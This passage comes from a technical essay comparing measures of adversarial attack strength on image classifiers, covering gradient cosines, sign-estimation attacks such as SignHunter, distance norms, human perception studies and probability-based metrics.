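The first-order formula makes this less surprising. With a random 20% of the signs set correctly, the expected gain is 20% of FGSM's, which is what FGSM would gain with a budget of 0.01. Ordinary image classifiers are vulnerable to changes of about that size, so the experiment shows that a budget of 0.05 is far more than many images need. An attack with a cosine of 1 still has five times the first-order gain of one with a cosine of 0.2, and the experiment doesn't show that the two are nearly as strong as each other.

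The top-k and random-k conditions have the same expected cosine between signs at every percentage, but top-k has the larger expected gain unless all the magnitudes are equal. In the ten-input example, correctly setting the signs of two randomly chosen inputs gives an expected gain of 3.8 out of 19, while doing so for the two inputs with the largest magnitudes gives 11. Real gradients are less concentrated in a few entries. If the entries followed a normal distribution, the largest 20% would hold about 44% of the total magnitude, so top-k would gain a little over twice as much as random-k.

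Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly also ran the experiment on MNIST and CIFAR-10, counting only images that the model had classified correctly before the attack. On all three data sets, setting the top 30% of signs correctly led to a misclassification rate of around 70%. The L∞ budgets were generous, at 0.3 for MNIST and 12 out of 255 for CIFAR-10. The corrupted attacks did much worse on those two data sets under L2 budgets, which allowed a sign step of only about 0.11 per pixel on MNIST. The cosine needed for a successful attack therefore depends on the model and budget.

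### Searching for the signs

These results suggest that an attacker without access to gradients could try to recover only their signs. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly call this the gradient sign estimation problem. The attacker can query the loss at a limited number of inputs, and must find the sign vector $q$ that differs from the reference signs in the fewest coordinates, i.e. has the smallest Hamming distance to them. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly describe this as equivalent to maximising the directional derivative $\sum_i q_i g_i$.

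The two goals have the same perfect solution, but they can rank imperfect solutions differently. Attack A has a Hamming distance of 1 and a negative directional derivative, while attack C has a distance of 4 and a derivative of 11. The rankings are guaranteed to match only when all the gradient magnitudes are equal. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly found that gradient magnitudes were concentrated on all three data sets, so real images are probably much closer to having equal magnitudes than the ten-input example is. Ilyas and colleagues had instead posed the problem as finding a unit vector with the largest expected inner product with the true gradient, which takes magnitudes into account.

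Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's attack, SignHunter, also increases the directional derivative in practice. It starts with an arbitrary sign vector, flips all the signs at once, and keeps the flip if the loss doesn't fall. Then it does the same for each half of the coordinates, each quarter, and so on down to single coordinates, which takes about $2d$ queries. In effect, it keeps a flip when the coordinates whose signs the flip corrects have at least as much total gradient magnitude as those whose signs it makes wrong.

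SignHunter often succeeds long before it determines the individual gradient signs. Against an undefended MNIST model with a perturbation budget of 0.3, it fooled the model on all 1,000 images with an average of 12 queries. After 12 queries, the search has flipped signs only in blocks of about 98 pixels or more, so most of the signs within each block are still undetermined.

In one test on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget, SignHunter beat FGSM, the attack whose signs it estimates. SignHunter failed on 21% of images, using an average of 692 queries, while FGSM with every sign correct failed on 32%. Curvature is a likely reason. SignHunter measures the loss after a step of the full budget, so it can favour signs that work well at that distance, while FGSM uses the slope at the clean input. SignHunter can also take a second step, but only after a full pass of about 6,000 queries, so most of its successes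 must have come before then.

### Estimated gradients compared with true ones

Other black-box attacks estimate a gradient by trying random directions. In the hardest setting, the attacker sees only the predicted label. *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) searches for the direction in which the distance from the clean image to the nearest misclassified point is shortest. It uses one query per random change of direction to check whether the change shortens this distance. It then adds up the random changes, reversing those that shortened the distance. The sum is an imperfect estimate of the distance's gradient, and the attack steps against it.

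Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, worked out how imperfect it is. For $q$ random directions at right angles to each other in $d$ dimensions, the expected cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{2q}{\pi d}}$$

With 200 directions, the cosine similarity is 0.20 for a CIFAR-10 image but 0.03 for an ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels. An estimator that also used how much each direction helped would reach about 0.26 on CIFAR-10. Discarding that information therefore lowers the cosine by a fifth, but measuring it would take a search with many queries for every direction. The saving in queries is worth the lower cosine, and Sign-OPT needed five to ten times fewer queries than earlier attacks.

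Ma and colleagues improved the estimate by adding the gradient of a surrogate, a different model to which the attacker has full access. By their formulas, an estimate from 50 random directions on CIFAR-10 has a cosine of about 0.10 with the true gradient. Replacing one of the 50 with a surrogate gradient that has a cosine of 0.2 with the true one raises this to about 0.22. These values were calculated from geometry, not measured on a network, but the attacks also improved. Against ResNet-101, an ImageNet classifier, using one surrogate reduced the average L2 size of the perturbation after 10,000 queries from 4.8 to 2.2.

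Very small cosines can be useful on large images. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) derives how much weight an attacker who can see the loss should give to a surrogate's gradient. With 50 queries per step on ImageNet, the attacker should use the surrogate's gradient alone once its cosine with the true gradient exceeds about 0.019. The paper's baseline attack had no surrogate and used 50 random directions per step, which implies a cosine of about 0.014. An attack can make up for poor directions by taking more steps, and the baseline still succeeded on 97.7% of images against an undefended Inception v3, with an average of 1,309 queries.

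The cosine also varies with how the two models were trained. *RobustBlack* (2024) reports average cosines between the input gradients of many surrogate and target models over 1,000 ImageNet images. The gradients of defended models were more similar to those of other defended models than to those of ordinary models, even when the defended models had very different architectures and sizes. Using a defended surrogate also made attacks less effective against ordinary models. This is consistent with a higher cosine helping an attack to transfer, although other differences between the models could contribute.

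A defender can also lower the cosine deliberately. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) do this by changing the probabilities a model returns to users. Their method makes the inner product between the true gradient and the gradient visible to the attacker as small as possible, preferably negative, while keeping the top class the same and limiting the total change in the probabilities. They report that this substantially reduced the success rates of attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

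Their theoretical argument is weaker than they suggest. It shows that misaligned gradients loosen an upper bound on how far the attacker remains from a solution, but a looser bound doesn't prove that the attack must take longer. A strongly negative cosine is also useful to an attacker who knows about it, because they can step in the opposite direction.

The defence shows why the choice of reference gradient matters. An attacker could estimate the gradient of the altered probabilities almost perfectly and still move the input in the wrong direction. Anyone testing an attack on such a system should compare the attack's estimate with the gradient of the underlying model.

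### At the clean input, along the path and at the end

The cosine can be taken only at the clean input for a one-step attack, but at many different points for PGD, where the results can vary greatly depending on the point chosen.

Comparing two attacks at the clean input is fair because both start from the same image, but it covers only the first step. Ilyas and colleagues followed an attack that estimates its gradients from queries, and found that the true gradients at successive steps had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. At that rate, if each change in direction were independent of the previous ones, the cosine with the first gradient would fall to 0.35 after ten steps and 0.12 after twenty.

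Cheng, Dong and colleagues tracked the cosine between a surrogate's gradient and the true one during attacks on Inception v3, and found that the surrogate was useful at first but became less so with each step. Results from Ma and colleagues, who attacked a vision transformer using ResNet-50, a different type of network, as the surrogate, fit this pattern. After 2,000 queries, the surrogate had reduced the average perturbation from 25.3 to 22.7, but by 10,000 queries the attack did better without it, at 4.6 against 5.2. The surrogate version also uses more queries for each estimate, which may partly explain the reversal.

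The cosine can change along the path even when both attacks use the same model, because a successful attack changes the model's predictions. In the earlier ten-class example, the cosine between the gradients of the complementary and ordinary losses was 0.70 when the model was confidently correct and −0.44 when it was confident in a third class. A successful reference attack may take the model from the first state to the second, so the cosine averaged over the whole path could be near zero even though the gradients agreed well at the start.

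What the cosine shows also depends on which attack's path the researchers follow. Along the reference's path, it shows whether the other attack would take a similar next step, but from points that attack might never reach by itself. Following the other attack's own path is more relevant to its strength, because the cosine then shows how good its directions are at the points where it uses them.

Gradient signs become less reliable near the end of an attack. If PGD converges to a maximum, the gradient points outwards at every coordinate that has reached its limit and is close to zero at the others. (FOSC, a measure of convergence, is based on this condition.) The signs of the near-zero entries are mostly noise, but sign agreement gives them the same weight as the rest. Two attacks also end at different points, so their final gradients differ because of location as well as loss. Computing both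 gradients at the same finished example removes the difference in location.

*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) compares gradients for an attacker who must both fool a CIFAR-10 classifier and evade a detector of adversarial examples. Across 1,000 successful PGD examples, the gradient that promotes misclassification and the gradient that lowers one of the detector's two scores had a median cosine similarity of −0.762, and the cosine was negative for 99.8% of the examples. At those points, a small step towards one goal therefore usually works against the other. Yet with the detector set to flag 5% of clean images, running PGD on both goals together fooled the classifier and evaded the detector on 77% to 79% of the images that the classifier had originally got right.

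## Distance from the clean input and distance from the reference example

Researchers can also compare the finished images instead of the gradients. Let $x_{\text{adv}}$ be an attack's example and $x_{\text{ref}}$ the reference attack's example, both made from the same clean input $x$. Two distances are easy to confuse:

$$D_{\text{clean}} = \|x_{\text{adv}} - x\|, \qquad D_{\text{ref}} = \|x_{\text{adv}} - x_{\text{ref}}\|$$

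$D_{\text{clean}}$ is the size of the perturbation, so it shows how much of the budget the attack used and roughly how visible the change may be. $D_{\text{ref}}$ shows how similar the attack's example is to the reference attack's example. When $D_{\text{ref}}$ is small, the attack has usually changed the image a lot, because the reference attack does.

### A single full-sized step

FGSM moves every coordinate by the full budget $\varepsilon$, so its L1 distance from the clean input is $\varepsilon d$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates, unless the pixel range limits some of the moves. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels and a budget of 0.3, the distance is 235.2. The distance doesn't depend on the signs of the moves, so it is the same for noise that randomly moves each pixel up or down by 0.3, and for an attack with every sign wrong. The L2 and L∞ distances don't distinguish these cases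 either, since they are 8.4 and 0.3 in all three.

The distance from the reference example does depend on the signs. Where two one-step attacks agree on the sign, their examples are identical. Where they disagree, one is at $x_i + \varepsilon$ and the other at $x_i - \varepsilon$, which are $2\varepsilon$ apart. With sign agreement $A$, and with $\cos = 2A - 1$ for the cosine between the signs, the L1 distance is

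$$D_{\text{ref}} = 2\varepsilon d\,(1 - A) = \varepsilon d\,(1 - \cos)$$

For one-step attacks, distance from the reference example is the cosine test in different units, so reporting both adds no evidence. It also has the same weakness. In the earlier ten-input example, attack A ends up $2\varepsilon$ from the reference example and lowers the loss, while attack C ends up $8\varepsilon$ from it and raises the loss.

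The table gives L1 distances for a 784-pixel image whose pixels are all grey enough to move 0.3 either way.

| Attack | Distance from clean input | Cosine between signs | Distance from reference example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (FGSM) | 235.2 | 1 | 0 |
| 90% of signs correct | 235.2 | 0.8 | 47.0 |
| Random signs (average) | 235.2 | 0 | 235.2 |
| Every sign wrong | 235.2 | −1 | 470.4 |
| Correct signs, half the step | 117.6 | 1 | 117.6 |
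| No change | 0 | undefined | 235.2 |

Random noise is on average as far from the reference example as the untouched image is. The identity does not hold for the half-sized step, whose signs are all correct but whose distance from the reference is 117.6 instead of zero.

A more general formula covers these cases. If the reference has moved every coordinate to its limit, with signs $s_i$, and the other attack's perturbation is $\delta$, then

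$$D_{\text{ref}} = \varepsilon d - \sum_i s_i \delta_i$$

The sum is the first-order gain the attack would have if every entry of the reference gradient had magnitude one. So the distance accounts for how far the attack moves in the reference's direction, but it weights all coordinates equally.

### Many steps and black pixels

With PGD, the final position of a pixel depends on the whole path. For example, with 40 steps of 0.01 and a limit of 0.3, a pixel that goes up for 25 steps and down for 15 ends only 0.10 above its clean value. The limit can also erase early disagreements between two attacks. If they move a pixel in opposite directions for the first five steps and then both raise it for the other 35, both finish at the limit. If they both raise it for the first 35 steps and disagree for the last five, they finish 0.05 apart.

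Some pixels also settle at a value inside the allowed range because the loss peaks there. PGD then steps back and forth across the peak, so two attacks can have opposite gradient signs at a pixel even when their pixel values are almost the same. The distance between the finished examples is a better measure than sign agreement in this case, because it is small when the values are close.

Clipping to the valid pixel range matters more on MNIST than on CIFAR-10 because MNIST images have a large uniform background, as *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks* (2018) points out. If one attack raises a black pixel and another would lower it, clipping leaves them $\varepsilon$ apart instead of $2\varepsilon$. Two attacks on an MNIST image could therefore each agree with the reference on 90% of signs and still be at different distances from it. The distance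 would be about 23.5 if all the disagreements were at black pixels, and about 47 if they were all at mid-grey ones.

Clipping also means that full-sized steps can differ in their distance from the clean input. On a purely black-and-white image, random signs would give an average distance of 117.6, because clipping would cancel half of the changes. An attack could reach the maximum of 235.2 by brightening every black pixel and darkening every white one. This requires no knowledge of the model, so a larger distance still isn't evidence of a stronger attack.

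*Adversarial Training with Complementary Labels* used 40-step attacks on images of this kind, so its L1 curves are not rescaled copies of its cosine curves.

### Attacks that seek the smallest perturbation

Distance from the clean input measures an attack's strength when the goal is to cause an error with as small a change as possible. All successful attacks then achieve the same result, so the one with the smallest perturbation is the strongest.

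Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, define the quantity that these attacks try to find:

$$d_\theta(x, y) = \min \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that the model misclassifies } x + \delta$$

The quantity $d_\theta(x, y)$ is the distance from the input $x$ to the model's decision boundary. Ding and colleagues call it the margin, meaning a distance between inputs, not the difference between class scores defined earlier. Every successful attack gives an upper bound on this distance, and a smaller bound is closer to the true value. The distance also connects the two ways of judging attacks, because a perfect attack with a fixed budget causes an error on exactly those inputs for which $d_\theta(x, y)$ is no larger than the budget.

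Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest perturbation by minimising

$$\|\delta\| + c\, f(x + \delta)$$

where $f$ is zero or less only if the model predicts the chosen wrong class. (Their L2 attack uses the squared norm.) The constant $c$ sets how much an error is worth relative to distance. In their test on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1. With $c$ above 1 it always succeeded, but with larger perturbations than necessary. They therefore search for a good value of $c$ separately for each image.

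On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack needed an average distance of 0.17 to cause any error, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool, an earlier attack that repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps towards the nearest boundary. On MNIST, the figures were 1.36 and 2.11. The L∞ results were closer. Carlini and Wagner's attack averaged 0.13 on MNIST, against 0.14 for iterated FGSM and 0.22 for a single FGSM step of the smallest size that worked. On CIFAR-10, iterated FGSM did slightly better than their attack, at 0.0078 against 0.0092. These CIFAR-10 distances are two or three levels on an 8-bit pixel scale, so Carlini and Wagner had to round their images to valid pixel values and repair any attack that the rounding broke.

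Average distances are only comparable if the attacks succeed on the same images. When Carlini and Wagner aimed at the hardest wrong class for each MNIST image, a penalty based on the gap between probabilities gave an average L2 distance of 2.93, while one based on the gap between logits gave 6.03. The first average looks better because it covers only the 18% of images on which that attack succeeded, while the second attack succeeded on all of them.

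A minimum-distance attack can also look weak when judged by the loss it reaches, because it isn't designed to increase the loss further once the model is wrong. Carlini and Wagner's attack has a setting that requires the wrong class to lead by a larger margin, which generally takes a larger perturbation.

### Why distances in different norms don't compare

Against the same MNIST model, Carlini and Wagner's three attacks produced adversarial examples at average distances of 8.5 in L0 (the number of changed pixels), 1.36 in L2 and 0.13 in L∞. These numbers don't show which attack came closest to the clean input, because each measures something different.

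The same perturbation can have different sizes under different norms. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) points out that if an attack changes $s$ coordinates by an amount $a$ each, its $p$-norm is $a s^{1/p}$. This formula can convert a budget from one norm to another, but the two budgets would still allow different attacks. On CIFAR-10, for example, the largest L2 size that an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows is 1.74. An attacker with an L2 budget of 1.74 could change three coordinates from 0 to 1, which the L∞ budget forbids.

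L0 can be counted in two ways for colour images. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour values changes, while some other researchers count each changed colour value separately, which can make the L0 distance up to three times as large for the same perturbation.

### Do norms match what people see?

Many researchers limit the norm of the change so that people won't notice it, or will at least see the same object. Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms. About half of the 27 did so because earlier papers had, and none of the rest gave evidence that norms match human perception.

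Two images can look alike even when the norm of their difference is large. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) shows two CIFAR-10 images that look much the same after a slight rotation and shift, although each is at an L2 distance of at least 15.83 from its original. That is about nine times the largest L2 distance possible under an L∞ budget of 8/255.

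Sharif and colleagues also tested whether a small norm is sufficient. They recruited 399 people for three online studies, one for each norm, and asked each person to label 25 images, choosing from ten options. One group saw clean images, another saw ordinary adversarial examples, and a third saw images that were about as far from the originals as the ordinary examples but were designed to mislead people as well as the model. The table shows how often participants chose the correct label.

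| Norm and data set | Clean images | Ordinary adversarial examples | Examples designed to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

For the L0 distance, a team member edited the digits by hand and changed only 4.5% of the pixels on average, slightly fewer than the ordinary attack changed, yet almost nobody recognised the original digit.

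The CIFAR-10 results are weaker evidence against norms because the distance limits were very large. They were 6 for L2 and 0.1 for L∞, each more than three times the distance possible under an L∞ limit of 8/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledged that smaller limits might make it impossible to fool people, although some ordinary attacks would then fail too.

The attacks in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) change MNIST digits within L0 and L∞ limits so that people see a different digit but the model's prediction stays the same. Models that were more robust to ordinary attacks agreed with people less often on these images. This matters for measuring strength because, if the limit is large enough to turn a 3 into an 8, a high loss on the label "3" no longer shows that the model has made a mistake.

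Sen and colleagues studied when people notice a change to an image, which is different from whether they can recognise the object in it. Participants gradually increased a perturbation until they could just see it. The study used three ImageNet pictures and ten kinds of perturbation, and analysed answers from the 42 of 68 participants who passed the attention checks. On a picture of a panda, participants typically noticed a change to 96 scattered pixels at an L1 size of about 8,900 (with pixel values from 0 to 255). They noticed an FGSM perturbation only at about 1,070,000, roughly 120 times larger.

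Another test ruled out all the $p$-norms. Two perturbations that change the same number of coordinates by the same amount have equal norms for every $p$, so if any of these norms matched perception, people should notice both perturbations at the same strength. On a picture of a cat, participants noticed a change to 288 red values at a median strength of 62 when the pixels were scattered, but at 37 when they were around the eyes. The 3-norm fitted the answers best, though still poorly. The participants had seen the original picture, but someone inspecting images in practice may not have.

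Measures based on neural networks do better in some tests. LPIPS compares two images by how differently they activate the inner layers of an image classifier. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), a version based on the classifier AlexNet had a correlation of 0.94 with human judgements across seven types of attack. The paper also plots each attack's success rate against how often people could detect it, which makes it possible to compare attacks that use different norms.

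But LPIPS is built from a classifier, so an attack on a classifier may also distort LPIPS distances. The German organisation appliedAI compared adversarial images with images carrying perturbations made for other pictures. When the attack and LPIPS used the same network, VGG-16, the LPIPS distance from the original was larger for the real adversarial images. With AlexNet inside LPIPS, this difference almost vanished for PGD, but it remained for attacks that limit how much brightness moves around the image rather than a pixel norm. appliedAI concluded that researchers still need to ask people. Part of the difference could be real, though, since a perturbation may be more or less visible on a picture it wasn't made for.

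The best argument for norms is that a fair comparison between attacks needs only the same limit for every attack, not a perfect model of human vision. A norm provides an exact limit that is quick to compute and can't be gamed. This is a good reason to keep using norms to measure strength, but it doesn't justify calling the resulting examples imperceptible.

### Attacks without a norm limit

Some attacks have no norm limit and are instead designed to keep the image's meaning. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) altered colours or textures and showed people each adversarial image beside its original for three seconds. Participants picked the adversarial image as the realistic one 47.6% of the time for the colour attack and 43.3% for the texture attack. If they couldn't tell the two images apart, the expected rate would be 50%.

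Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack*, generate new pictures of an object, such as a particular corgi in a new pose and setting, that a classifier mistakes for a chosen wrong class. The pictures are new, so there is no single clean input from which to measure a perturbation. The paper reports success rates and two similarity scores, one from a user study and one from CLIP, a model that represents the content of images as vectors.

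| Attack | Success against ResNet-50 | Similarity in user study | Similarity by CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCF (changes colours) | 1% | 0.19 | 0.87 |
| ACA | 6% | 0.28 | 0.79 |
| DiffAttack | 84% | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| ProbAttack (starts from one image) | 59% | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Concept-based, cautious selection | 98% | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Concept-based, aggressive selection | 98% | 0.88 | 0.80 |

The concept-based attack succeeds most often and was rated highest in the user study. However, NCF, which the users rated lowest, has the highest CLIP score, so the similarity ranking depends heavily on how similarity is measured. Zhang and colleagues also used seven automatic image-quality scores, two of which were better for the concept-based images than for the clean photographs. These scores are computed from each image alone, so an attack can score well with an image that looks nothing like the original.

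## Change in the predicted probability of the true label

A finished example can lie close to the reference example and still leave the model's prediction almost unchanged. The prediction shift, $p_y(x) - p_y(x_{\text{adv}})$, measures how much the example lowers the predicted probability of the true label. It is the most direct of the three tests because it is computed from the model's output and the true label, without a reference attack.

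Since $p_y(x_{\text{adv}})$ lies between 0 and 1, the clean probability $p_y(x)$ limits the shift to between $p_y(x) - 1$ and $p_y(x)$. If the model gives a clean cat picture a probability of 0.90 for cat, the shift from any attack lies between −0.10 and 0.90. A negative shift means the attack made the model more confident in the right answer, which can happen when the attack uses a wrong guess at the label.

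When several attacks start from the same clean input on the same model, they all have the same clean probability, $p_y(x)$. Ranking them by shift therefore gives the same order as ranking them by the final probability of the true label, lowest first, or by cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, highest first. Subtracting the clean probability only ensures that an attack with no effect scores 0.

When averaged over many images, the shift in probability and the loss can rank attacks differently. Suppose a two-class model gives the true label a probability of 0.90 on each of two images. Attack A lowers both to 0.40, while attack B leaves one at 0.90 and lowers the other to 0.01. Attack A has the larger average shift (0.50 against 0.445) and causes two errors, while B causes one. But B has the higher average loss (2.36 against 0.92), because the negative logarithm rises steeply as the probability approaches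 zero.

### Different models and different stages of training

A barely trained model with ten classes gives each a probability of about 0.1, so even an attack that drives the true label's probability to zero shifts it by only 0.1. Later in training, the same model might give the true label 0.95, and a weak attack that lowers this to 0.80 would shift it by 0.15. As with the cosine, a rise in the shift during training may therefore show only that the model has become more confident, so shifts are comparable only at the same point in training.

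Dividing the shift by the clean probability corrects for the limited range, and gives 1 for the perfect attack and 0.16 for the feeble one. But the ratio is unreliable when the clean probability is tiny. A drop from 0.02 to 0.01 would score 0.5, although the model already assigned the true label very little probability.

Fully trained models also differ in how much probability they give the true label before an attack, which limits how far the attack can lower it. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 adversarially trained models with ordinarily trained models of the same architectures and found that the robust models were generally less confident, even on clean images. A smaller shift on a robust model is therefore partly due to its lower starting probability, though its resistance to the attack presumably matters more. Architecture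 also affects confidence. Two designs had unusually low confidence on CIFAR-10 with or without adversarial training, and one of them combined three networks.

### Multiplying all the scores

Multiplying every score by the same positive number changes a model's probabilities but not its decisions, which depend only on which class has the highest score. Suppose an attack on a two-class model moves the margin from +1 to −1. The probability of the true label falls from 0.73 to 0.27, a shift of 0.46. If we multiply all the scores by ten, the same perturbation causes the same error, but the margin moves from +10 to −10 and the shift becomes 0.9999.

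The same multiplication can also shrink a shift almost to zero. An attack that lowers the margin from 3 to 1 has a shift of 0.22 on the original model and 0.00005 on the scaled one. As the multiplier grows, the shift approaches 1 for inputs whose predictions the attack changes from right to wrong, −1 for inputs whose predictions it corrects, and 0 for the rest, so the average shift approaches the drop in accuracy. With a multiplier close to zero, every shift is close to zero.

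Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) give real examples of such scaling in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. They took a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative and divided its scores by a very large or very small constant. The last column below, calculated from their averages, gives the shift for a review that starts out correctly classified with the average confidence on clean reviews and ends up misclassified with the average confidence on attacked reviews.

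| Version of the model | Accuracy on clean reviews | Mean confidence, clean | Mean confidence, attacked | Shift for a typical reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.96% | 97.08% | 86.04% | 0.83 |
| Scores scaled up | 88.96% | 99.98% | 99.95% | 0.999 |
| Scores scaled down | 88.96% | 50.00007% | 50.00004% | 0.000001 |

Nobody has to scale the scores on purpose for this to happen. Raina and colleagues found that normalising gradients during training raised the mean confidence to 99.96% and left accuracy nearly the same. Carlini and Wagner studied defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first. It raised the average total size of the logits on a clean input from 5.8 to 482. (Scores that large can also make the cross-entropy gradient vanish, which weakens the attack itself.)

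Switching to cross-entropy or the margin doesn't solve the problem. In the two-class example, scaling by ten increases the rise in cross-entropy from 1 to 10 and the fall in margin from 2 to 20. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed a loss that does ignore scale, the difference of logits ratio:

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{Z_y - \max_{i \ne y} Z_i}{Z_{(1)} - Z_{(3)}}$$

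Here $Z_{(1)}$ and $Z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. The numerator is the margin, and the loss is positive only when the model is wrong. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change the loss, because the multiplier cancels. For the cat image, the loss is −0.5 whether the scores are 2, 1 and 0 or 20, 10 and 0.

Croce and Hein designed this loss for attacks to maximise, and it can be misleading as a measure of their results. If an attack raises the fox score from 0 to 1, the scores become 2, 1 and 1. The attack has done some harm, because the probability of cat falls from 0.67 to 0.58, but the ratio also falls, from −0.5 to −1, as if the model had become safer. The ratio also needs at least three classes. For comparing models, the error rate is the simplest measure that scaling can't affect.

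### What other measures add

The table shows six changes to the predicted probabilities of cat, dog and fox, where cat is the true label. The margins can be computed from the probabilities, because the difference between two scores equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another.

| Clean prediction | Altered prediction | Shift | Rise in cross-entropy | Margin | KL | Result |
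|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.005, 0.005 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 5.29 → 1.10 | 0.46 | Still right |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.30, 0.45, 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.13 → −0.41 | 0.03 | Now wrong |
| 0.99, 0.005, 0.005 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 0.98 | 4.60 | 5.29 → −4.58 | 4.52 | Now wrong |
| 0.99, 0.005, 0.005 | 0.0001, 0.9998, 0.0001 | 0.99 | 9.20 | 5.29 → −9.21 | 9.10 | Now wrong |
| 0.60, 0.35, 0.05 | 0.60, 0.05, 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0.54 → 0.54 | 0.58 | Still right |
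| 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | −0.70 | −2.08 | −2.08 → 2.08 | 1.46 | Now right |

A fall in the true label's probability from 0.99 to 0.60 is almost four times as large as one from 0.40 to 0.30, yet only the smaller fall causes an error. The rise in cross-entropy and the fall in margin are also larger for the harmless change. The sign of the final margin shows whether the prediction is wrong. The final probability alone determines whether the prediction is correct only if it is above 1/2, which guarantees a correct prediction, or below $1/K$, with $K$ classes, which guarantees an error. Between those values, the result depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the other classes.

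Cross-entropy is more informative than the shift when the true label's probability is already close to zero. Lowering that probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 adds only about 0.01 to the shift but 4.6 to the loss. This sensitivity is useful for judging an optimiser that is meant to raise the loss, but less useful for judging practical harm, since the model is confidently wrong at both probabilities. A few extreme examples can also dominate an average loss.

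When the model is very confident, the margin shows progress that barely changes the shift or the cross-entropy. If an attack lowers the true label's probability from 0.999999 to 0.99 in a two-class model, the shift and the rise in cross-entropy are both about 0.01, while the margin falls by two thirds, from 13.8 to 4.6. A slightly larger budget might then be enough to cause an error. But the margin compares the true class with only one other class, so it doesn't measure the probability that the true label loses to the rest.

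The misclassification rate treats an example that almost changes the prediction the same as one that has no effect. It can also be counted in two ways, which *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) distinguishes. Adversarial damage is, for this purpose, the drop in accuracy, and adversarial vulnerability is the probability that some allowed perturbation changes the predicted class. A change from one wrong class to another adds to vulnerability but not to damage. The two are equal if the model makes no mistakes on clean inputs.

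Wei, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, argue that the success rate alone can't describe an attack's effect. They add a separate success rate for each class and the average entropy of the predictions, which is higher when the model spreads its probability more evenly. The rates by class are useful because an attack may succeed on nearly every picture of a cat but hardly any of a ship. Entropy is a poor substitute for the change in the true label's probability, because a two-class model that goes from 99% sure of the right answer to 99% sure of the wrong one has the same entropy before and after.

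Like entropy, KL divergence needs no true label:

$$\text{KL} = \sum_i p_i(x) \log \frac{p_i(x)}{p_i(x_{\text{adv}})} = \sum_i p_i(x)\left[L(x_{\text{adv}}, i) - L(x, i)\right]$$

The right-hand side is the average rise in cross-entropy over all possible labels, weighted by the model's clean probabilities. KL divergence therefore uses the model's clean prediction in place of the true label. When that prediction is confident and correct, KL divergence almost equals the rise in cross-entropy on the true label, as in the rows of the table that start at 0.99. TRADES, a method of adversarial training, maximises this divergence to make its adversarial examples, so that step doesn't require true labels.

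KL divergence can be misleading when the clean prediction is uncertain or wrong. Swapping the probabilities of dog and fox gives a divergence of 0.58, although the probability of cat hasn't changed. Correcting a confident error gives 1.46, which looks like a very successful attack. KL divergence detects any change in the output, including changes among the wrong classes that the shift misses, but it doesn't show whether a change is harmful.

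*Adversarial Gain* (Henderson, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) scores examples by dividing the change in output by the change in input, and it measures the output change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Like KL divergence, this measure needs no label and can't distinguish an error from a correction. But it treats the two predictions symmetrically and can't exceed about 0.69 with natural logarithms, so single examples can't dominate an average as they can with KL divergence.

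### What an average shift can hide

Suppose a ten-class model gives the true label 0.95 on each of 100 clean images, and three attacks all have an average shift of 0.47:

- One attack lowers 50 images to 0.01 and has no effect on the other 50. It causes 50 errors.
- Another lowers every image to 0.48 and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine classes. It causes no errors.
- The last lowers every image to 0.48 and gives the remaining 0.52 to a single wrong class. It causes 100 errors.

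The average is more informative about the error rate when it is close to 0 or 1. Let $m$ be the average final probability of the true label. A correct prediction requires a probability of at least $1/K$, so at most a share $Km$ of the images can remain correct. In a ten-class model, an average of 0.05 therefore means that at least half of the images are misclassified. An error requires a probability of no more than 1/2, so the error rate can't exceed $2(1-m)$, which is 20% if the average is 0.90. For the same ten-class model, neither limit restricts the error rate when the average is 0.48.

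Corrections make averages even harder to interpret, because their negative shifts cancel some of the harm to other images. A histogram of the shifts would show both the corrections and any split between images whose true-label probability collapses and images whose probability barely changes. *Adversarial Training with Complementary Labels* plots only four images individually, which is too few to show how common such a split is.

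### When the right answer has changed

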